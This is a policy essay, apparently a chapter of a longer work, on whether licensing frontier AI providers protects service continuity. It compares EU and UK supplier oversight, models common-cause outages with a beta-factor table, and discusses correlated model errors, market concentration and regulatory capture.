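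DORA lets European supervisors inspect the suppliers they have designated as critical and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for refusing information or an inspection, but their recommendations are not binding. If a supplier ignores one, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier, which would cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

The British regime puts more of the duty directly on the supplier. A designated critical third party has to map the people and technology behind its important services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and rehearse its response to incidents. It must also plan for the end of a service, including how customers would recover their data and move elsewhere. Regulators can restrict a supplier that breaks the rules, or bar it from serving financial companies. This is close to the power to withdraw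 a license, although the supplier didn't need permission to start serving them.

Both regimes depend on customers having another provider to switch to. Raconteur reports that members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings together people from finance and technology, found that concentration is partly built into how companies supply AI, especially models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. A bank's plan to switch to the only other suitable provider will fail if all the other banks plan to switch to it too.

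The American proposals for licensing AI barely address continuity. The published versions and summaries of Salvador's scheme, ControlAI's three licenses, Jayapal's charter and the bills that followed the November election deal mainly with dangerous abilities, testing, security and the power to stop a model. None appears to require a continuity plan, escrow or an administrator. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut a system down, but the available summaries include no duty to help the people who were using it.

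An October 2026 essay published by Common Dreams comes closest to addressing the financial side of the problem. It proposes that developers be required to get a federal license before selling shares to the public and to contribute to insurance and compensation funds. The authority could order a pause that no computing contract could override. The author is right that fixed commitments on Anthropic's scale give a company a strong reason not to stop. But compensation pays people after they have been harmed, and the essay does not explain how a hospital would keep working during a pause.

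Lawmakers could add continuity conditions to any of these proposals. They could also impose nearly all the same duties without a license, by extending British-style supervision to providers that serve hospitals, utilities and city governments. The law could require reserves, notice and annual tests, with fines for providers that fall short. It could also create a special administration procedure, which could apply even if the failed company had never held a license.

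A license would be most useful before customers come to depend on a provider. Ofgem's reviews at 50,000 and 200,000 customers show how this could work in AI. Larch might start with a light license and need further permission before serving its hundredth hospital (an invented limit). It would get that permission only after showing that its fallback worked and its reserve was large enough. A refusal would stop Larch from growing but would not cut off existing customers. Ordinary supervision could impose the same limit through a binding rule, but the provider could keep expanding until an official noticed a problem and intervened.

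Once customers depend on a provider, the power to revoke its license does little to keep the service running. The threat of revocation can't make a company that has run out of money pay its cloud bill, and revoking the license would only make the service stop sooner. Ofgem could safely revoke the licenses of failed energy suppliers because it had already arranged for other companies to take their customers.

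## Whether licensing makes the market more fragile

Opponents of licensing argue that it would make provider failure more damaging. Their argument has four steps:

1. Getting and keeping a license costs time and money, so fewer companies enter the market.
2. A few large providers remain, each with more customers.
3. These providers follow the same rules and rent computers from the same suppliers.
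4. One event can therefore stop all of them, including the one a hospital was counting on as its backup.

The last step involves a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several providers that were meant to back each other up. Having many providers does not by itself prevent this. Britain had dozens of energy suppliers in 2021, but 29 failed in less than a year because all were vulnerable to rising wholesale prices.

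### What a license adds to the cost of entry

The evidence on entry costs comes from other industries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent and the market for those vendors had become 17 percent more concentrated. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the regulation and that new app releases fell by half. The regulation is not a licensing rule, but its costs fall most heavily on small companies.

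Banks need a license. Americans founded more than 100 a year between 1990 and 2008, and fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013, after regulators became stricter. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable.

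The main barrier to entering frontier AI is already the price of computing. If a license application cost $50 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of yearly spending for a developer that spends $50 billion, but a sixth for the hypothetical startup described earlier, which spends $300 million a year on research. If the startup had nothing else to sell, a 60-day wait for a decision would cost it about another $50 million in salaries and rented computers.

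Delay also takes away a challenger's chance to get ahead. The Business Times reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A startup with a brief lead could lose all of it while waiting for an official to read its safety case. A firm deadline for the authority would therefore protect new companies at least as much as a low fee would.

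### How concentrated the market already is

The market is concentrated even without licensing. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 2,770, well above the 1,800 at which American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated. Ramp's figures on business spending for July 2026 also suggest a large share for Anthropic, though many of its customers may also have been paying a rival.

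In September 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and model capability, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He gave no figures, and the Menlo estimate suggests that he overlooked Google. If he is roughly right, the concentration he fears arose without licensing, so licensing could at most make it worse or harder to undo.

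Credit rating agencies show how official approval can make market concentration last. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognize particular agencies, whose ratings then counted under financial regulations. Mergers and the difficulty of getting recognized left only three recognized agencies by the early 2000s, and all three gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed a few years later. Congress made recognition easier in 2006. Several more agencies entered, but the same three still account for about 95 percent of outstanding ratings. A license can help a few companies become established, and removing that barrier to entry later may not restore competition.

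China is a partial counterexample, because hundreds of AI services have passed its filing system. But most of them are far from the frontier, and regulators mainly check the services' output, which is easier than testing whether a model can hack into a power company.

### Shared suppliers and shared rules

The leading developers already rent computing from the same companies. Anthropic has made the commitments to Amazon and Microsoft described earlier, and in late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. A hospital that uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT as a backup may therefore depend on one cloud company for both.

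Providers can also share a supplier that few of their customers have heard of. On November 18, 2025, a configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, grew to twice its normal size and crashed the software that used it. For about three hours, many people who tried to open ChatGPT or Claude got error pages, although the models themselves had not failed.

AI developers also depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all the advanced chips they use, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips, but those already in data centers would keep working. Every provider would grow more slowly and have trouble replacing broken equipment. Customers would have months to prepare for these effects, whereas they have no time to prepare for a cloud outage.

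Licensing causes none of this, but it could add other shared causes of failure, especially if the authority prescribed methods instead of results. If every provider had to install the same approved monitoring program, a faulty update to that program could stop them all, as CrowdStrike's update did to Windows computers in 2024. The authority itself would be another shared cause. During the 43-day US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Food and Drug Administration could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. A similar shutdown at an AI authority would delay every new model at once, including updates that fixed a weakness if those needed approval.

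Officials can also act against several providers in quick succession. In June 2026 the government withdrew two of Anthropic's models from use and then, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note, reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's existing models stayed available, so this was not a common-cause failure, but it would have been much closer to one if the government had ordered both companies to switch off models customers already relied on.

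### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety equipment for nuclear plants and factories have long had to consider whether a backup will fail along with the thing it backs up. Their most widely used method for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model divides each component's failures into independent failures and failures from a shared cause. The beta factor, written *b* here, is the fraction that comes from a shared cause.

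The same arithmetic applies to AI providers. Let *p* be the probability that a given provider is unavailable at any moment, and *N* the number of providers. A shared cause takes all of them down with probability *b* × *p*. They can also all be down at once for unrelated reasons, with probability ((1 − *b*) × *p*)ᴺ. The chance that no provider is working is therefore about *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ᴺ.

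The table compares a market of five unlicensed providers with three versions of a smaller market. All the figures are invented, and the hours are per year.

| Market | *p* | *b* | One given provider down | All providers down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unlicensed providers | 2% | 5% | 175 hours | 0.10%, or 9 hours |
| Three unlicensed providers | 2% | 5% | 175 hours | 0.10%, or 9 hours |
| Three licensed providers with more in common | 1% | 15% | 88 hours | 0.15%, or 13 hours |
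| Three licensed providers with no more in common than before | 1% | 5% | 88 hours | 0.05%, or 4 hours |

In the third row, licensing has made each provider twice as reliable but given the providers more in common. A hospital that uses only one provider has 88 hours of downtime instead of 175, but the hours in which nobody in the country can get service rise from 9 to 13. The break-even point is a *b* of 10 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.10 percent, the same as in the unlicensed market.

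In the first two rows, losing two of five providers adds less than four minutes a year of total outage, because three providers are very unlikely to fail together by coincidence. Nearly all the danger comes from the shared causes. If only two providers remained, coincidence would start to matter and the total would rise to about 12 hours a year. So the opponents' argument depends much less on how many providers remain than on how much they have in common, at least until only two are left.

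Whether the third row is better or worse than the first depends on how harmful a total outage is. Licensing saves each customer about 88 hours of downtime a year but adds about 4 hours in which there is no other provider to switch to. For customers with no backup, the licensed market would be worse only if an hour lost in a total outage did more than about 21 times as much harm as an hour lost in an ordinary one. The comparison would be different for a hospital that is well practiced in switching to a second provider, since ordinary outages do it little harm and its main risk is a total outage.

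The right value of *b* for AI providers is unknown. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in an international standard for safety equipment that gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for control computers and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from 0.1 to 30 percent. They say the newer checklist's scores look somewhat arbitrary, and both checklists were written for industrial machines. An AI authority could get a better estimate by collecting outage records. To take another invented example, if a provider was down for 100 hours in a year, and its rivals were down for the same reason during 12 of those hours, its *b* for that year would be 12 percent. One year of records would not be enough, because one bad day at a cloud company could double the figure.

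The model also assumes that every shared cause disables every provider, whereas a real cloud outage might stop two out of three. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a total failure and leaves out partial failures, which can be serious if the remaining provider can't cope with the extra customers.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is what the components share that lets one cause affect them all. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. License conditions that deal with root causes, such as a requirement to test updates on a few servers first, lower *p*. To keep *b* down as well, the authority would have to ask each provider which suppliers it shares with the others, let providers choose different ways of meeting a condition, and avoid making them all install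 a required change on the same day. The fourth row of the table shows that total outages would then be half as long as in the unlicensed market, even with two fewer providers.

### Spare capacity

When one provider fails, the others have to take its customers. If one of five equal providers stops, each of the other four needs 25 percent more capacity. If one of three stops, each of the other two needs 50 percent more. To be ready for this, each provider could normally use at most 80 percent of its computers in a market of five, and at most 67 percent in a market of three.

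No company would willingly leave a third of its chips idle while demand exceeds supply. If every provider were using 90 percent of its capacity (an invented figure), the others could take on about 44 percent of a failed provider's work in the five-provider market, but only 22 percent in the three-provider market. This shortfall is a better argument against concentration than the chance of simultaneous outages, because it applies whenever a single provider fails, which is much more common.

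Unequal market shares make a failure harder to absorb. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of the market. If a provider that size failed, the others would need two-thirds more capacity to replace it. The extra demand may overload another provider and make it fail too. Engineers call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from common-cause failures because the first breakdown causes the second. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but they offer some relief because a hospital, for example, can run one on its own computers without competing for anyone else's capacity.

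### When models make the same mistakes

Providers can also fail together while all their services are running, if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against an expected 13 percent.

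Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A customer who chooses the two best models may therefore get less independence than one who chooses two mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers using the real models, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had decided independently, only about 0.3 percent would have got none.

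Models may agree partly because some questions have a wrong answer that any model is likely to choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by testing 38 models on ten benchmarks and using the other models' answers to estimate how often a given pair would agree on a wrong answer by chance. Pairs still shared more errors than chance would explain. The study also measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together. The more space this saves, the more patterns the answers have in common. Pairs that differed most by this measure had 48 percent less correlated failure than the most similar pairs. The statistical relationship was modest overall, but it held on all ten benchmarks. A buyer could use a test like this to choose a backup, instead of assuming that another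 company's model will be different.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. The results in programming are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but in another experiment it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement that fully independent models would have given.

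The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is probably inflated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they always moved together. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. Two unrelated forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this method, so a high figure doesn't prove that the models reason alike.

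These measurements can't be used to estimate *b*, because an error and an outage are different events. Two models could make identical mistakes while running in separate data centers on separate power grids, and two models with nothing else in common could run on the same cloud. Customers notice an outage within minutes and can solve it by switching providers, unless the same cause has taken down the new provider too. They may not notice a wrong answer for months, and another provider's model may give the same answer.

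Shared errors matter most when a customer uses one model to check another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's model makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 discharge letters. A checker that independently misses 5 percent of those letters will let 2 or 3 through, but one that is prone to half of the same mistakes will let through at least 25. The hospital would do better to have a nurse read a sample.

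If several providers' models share a flaw, an authority that responds by suspending them can cause a shared outage. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that eight other models could produce the same exploit code. An authority that applied its rules evenly would have had to suspend all nine or none. Before suspending several providers for the same flaw, an authority should check that essential customers would still have a service they could use.

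Licensing might give models the same blind spots if developers all train them to pass one official test, but nobody appears to have measured this. The agreement that Kim and colleagues found was among hundreds of unlicensed models, so keeping more providers in the market would not by itself produce independent answers.

### The capture argument

Critics of AI licensing use the term "regulatory capture" both when an agency serves its industry and when, at an earlier stage, established companies ask for rules that their rivals can't afford to comply with.

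The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman's testimony. They expected training to become so cheap that a licensing requirement would be hard to enforce. They also expected licensing to concentrate the market in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They doubted that regulators had the technical means to run a licensing system and warned that it could entrench the leading companies.

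Sacks applied the argument to Amodei's plan on November 30, 2026, the day the plan appeared. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that a large developer that sells a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs most easily, and that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, limits on using new models to build their successors, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Assessments and audits are fixed costs of the kind Sacks means. But the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one would slow the leaders most, because their own models do the most development work. The leader would still stay ahead if every company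 had to wait equally long.

In his September post, Sacks proposed instead that the two companies slow down if their models frighten them, since they face heavy liability for any serious cyberattack. This would place no burden on small firms, but it would leave the decision to two companies that compete with each other and with Google. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters.

People's motives for proposing a rule are a poor guide to its effects. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from a rule that restrains its rivals, so lawmakers would learn more by asking who would pay under each provision.

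### Thresholds, public testing and separation

Supporters of licensing answer Sacks mainly by pointing to the size thresholds described earlier, under which a business that adapts a small model to sort invoices would never need to apply. His objection is therefore much stronger against broader designs, such as Jayapal's charter for every AI company or ControlAI's licenses for applications, than against a license limited to frontier developers. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. An exemption based on size alone would cover those models, so it has to include some test of how dangerous a model is.

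Thresholds give the least help to companies that need a license but are too small to have a compliance department. If government laboratories tested models at public expense, these companies would not have to build their own teams of biologists and hackers. Drug regulation does something similar on a smaller scale. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, but a small company can get the fee waived for its first application.

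The government would still have the staffing problem described earlier. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new regulation. He distrusts the alternative of private testing firms modeled on the rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose securities they graded. He would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, the American organization that has long tested how products fail, with standards that developers do not write. Published results from such a body could help a new company, because a hospital can more easily trust an unknown provider that has a good independent score.

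A third reply combines safety rules with competition policy. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will be incomplete, because people reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores that the same large companies own. The expert agency they want would therefore also encourage competition. The strongest competition measure is structural separation between computing infrastructure and models, as in Jayapal's framework. A cloud company would then have no model of its own to favor over a customer's.

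Separation would help new developers get fair terms, but it would not reduce *b*, since developers would all still rent from the same few clouds. Separation might raise *b*. Google runs its own models on chips it designed, in its own data centers, so it shares fewer suppliers with OpenAI than Anthropic does. A Google model company cut off from those data centers would have to rent like everyone else, and hospitals would lose one of their more independent backups.

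### Valuable licenses and careful owners

Limited competition may also have a benefit. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) examines why American banks had become riskier. For decades, the law had protected banks from competition, which made a charter, or banking license, valuable, and a bank that failed lost its charter. As deregulation and new competitors made charters less valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, banks had less to lose. Keeley found that large banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, who evidently thought them safer.

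For example, a reckless shortcut might have an even chance of earning a provider $2 billion or destroying it (the figures are invented). If the company is worth $1 billion, its owners expect to gain $1 billion and lose $500 million, so they take the shortcut. If a scarce license makes the company worth $5 billion, the expected loss rises to $2.5 billion, so they refuse.

Later research partly supports Keeley. In the late nineteenth century, the founders of an American national bank needed twice as much capital in a town with more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck compared towns above and below that threshold. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew faster, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to fail. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn similarly found that the quality of the two leading credit rating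 agencies' ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

Others disagree. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects and may make the banks' loans less safe. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less common where a few banks dominated, but more common where regulation restricted competition, which doesn't fully fit either view. A market dominated by a few companies may be sturdier if they dominate because they are better than if they dominate because the law keeps others out.

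Keeley's argument applies less well to frontier AI than to banking in the 1970s. The leading developers already have a great deal to lose, even without a license. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 was the largest in history, according to The Business Times. The argument also requires owners to believe that recklessness could cost them the license, and they have little reason to believe this once three hundred hospitals can't work without their model. At that point the license protects the company's profits, and its customers' dependence makes the license hard to revoke, so the owners are freer to gamble than Keeley's bankers were.
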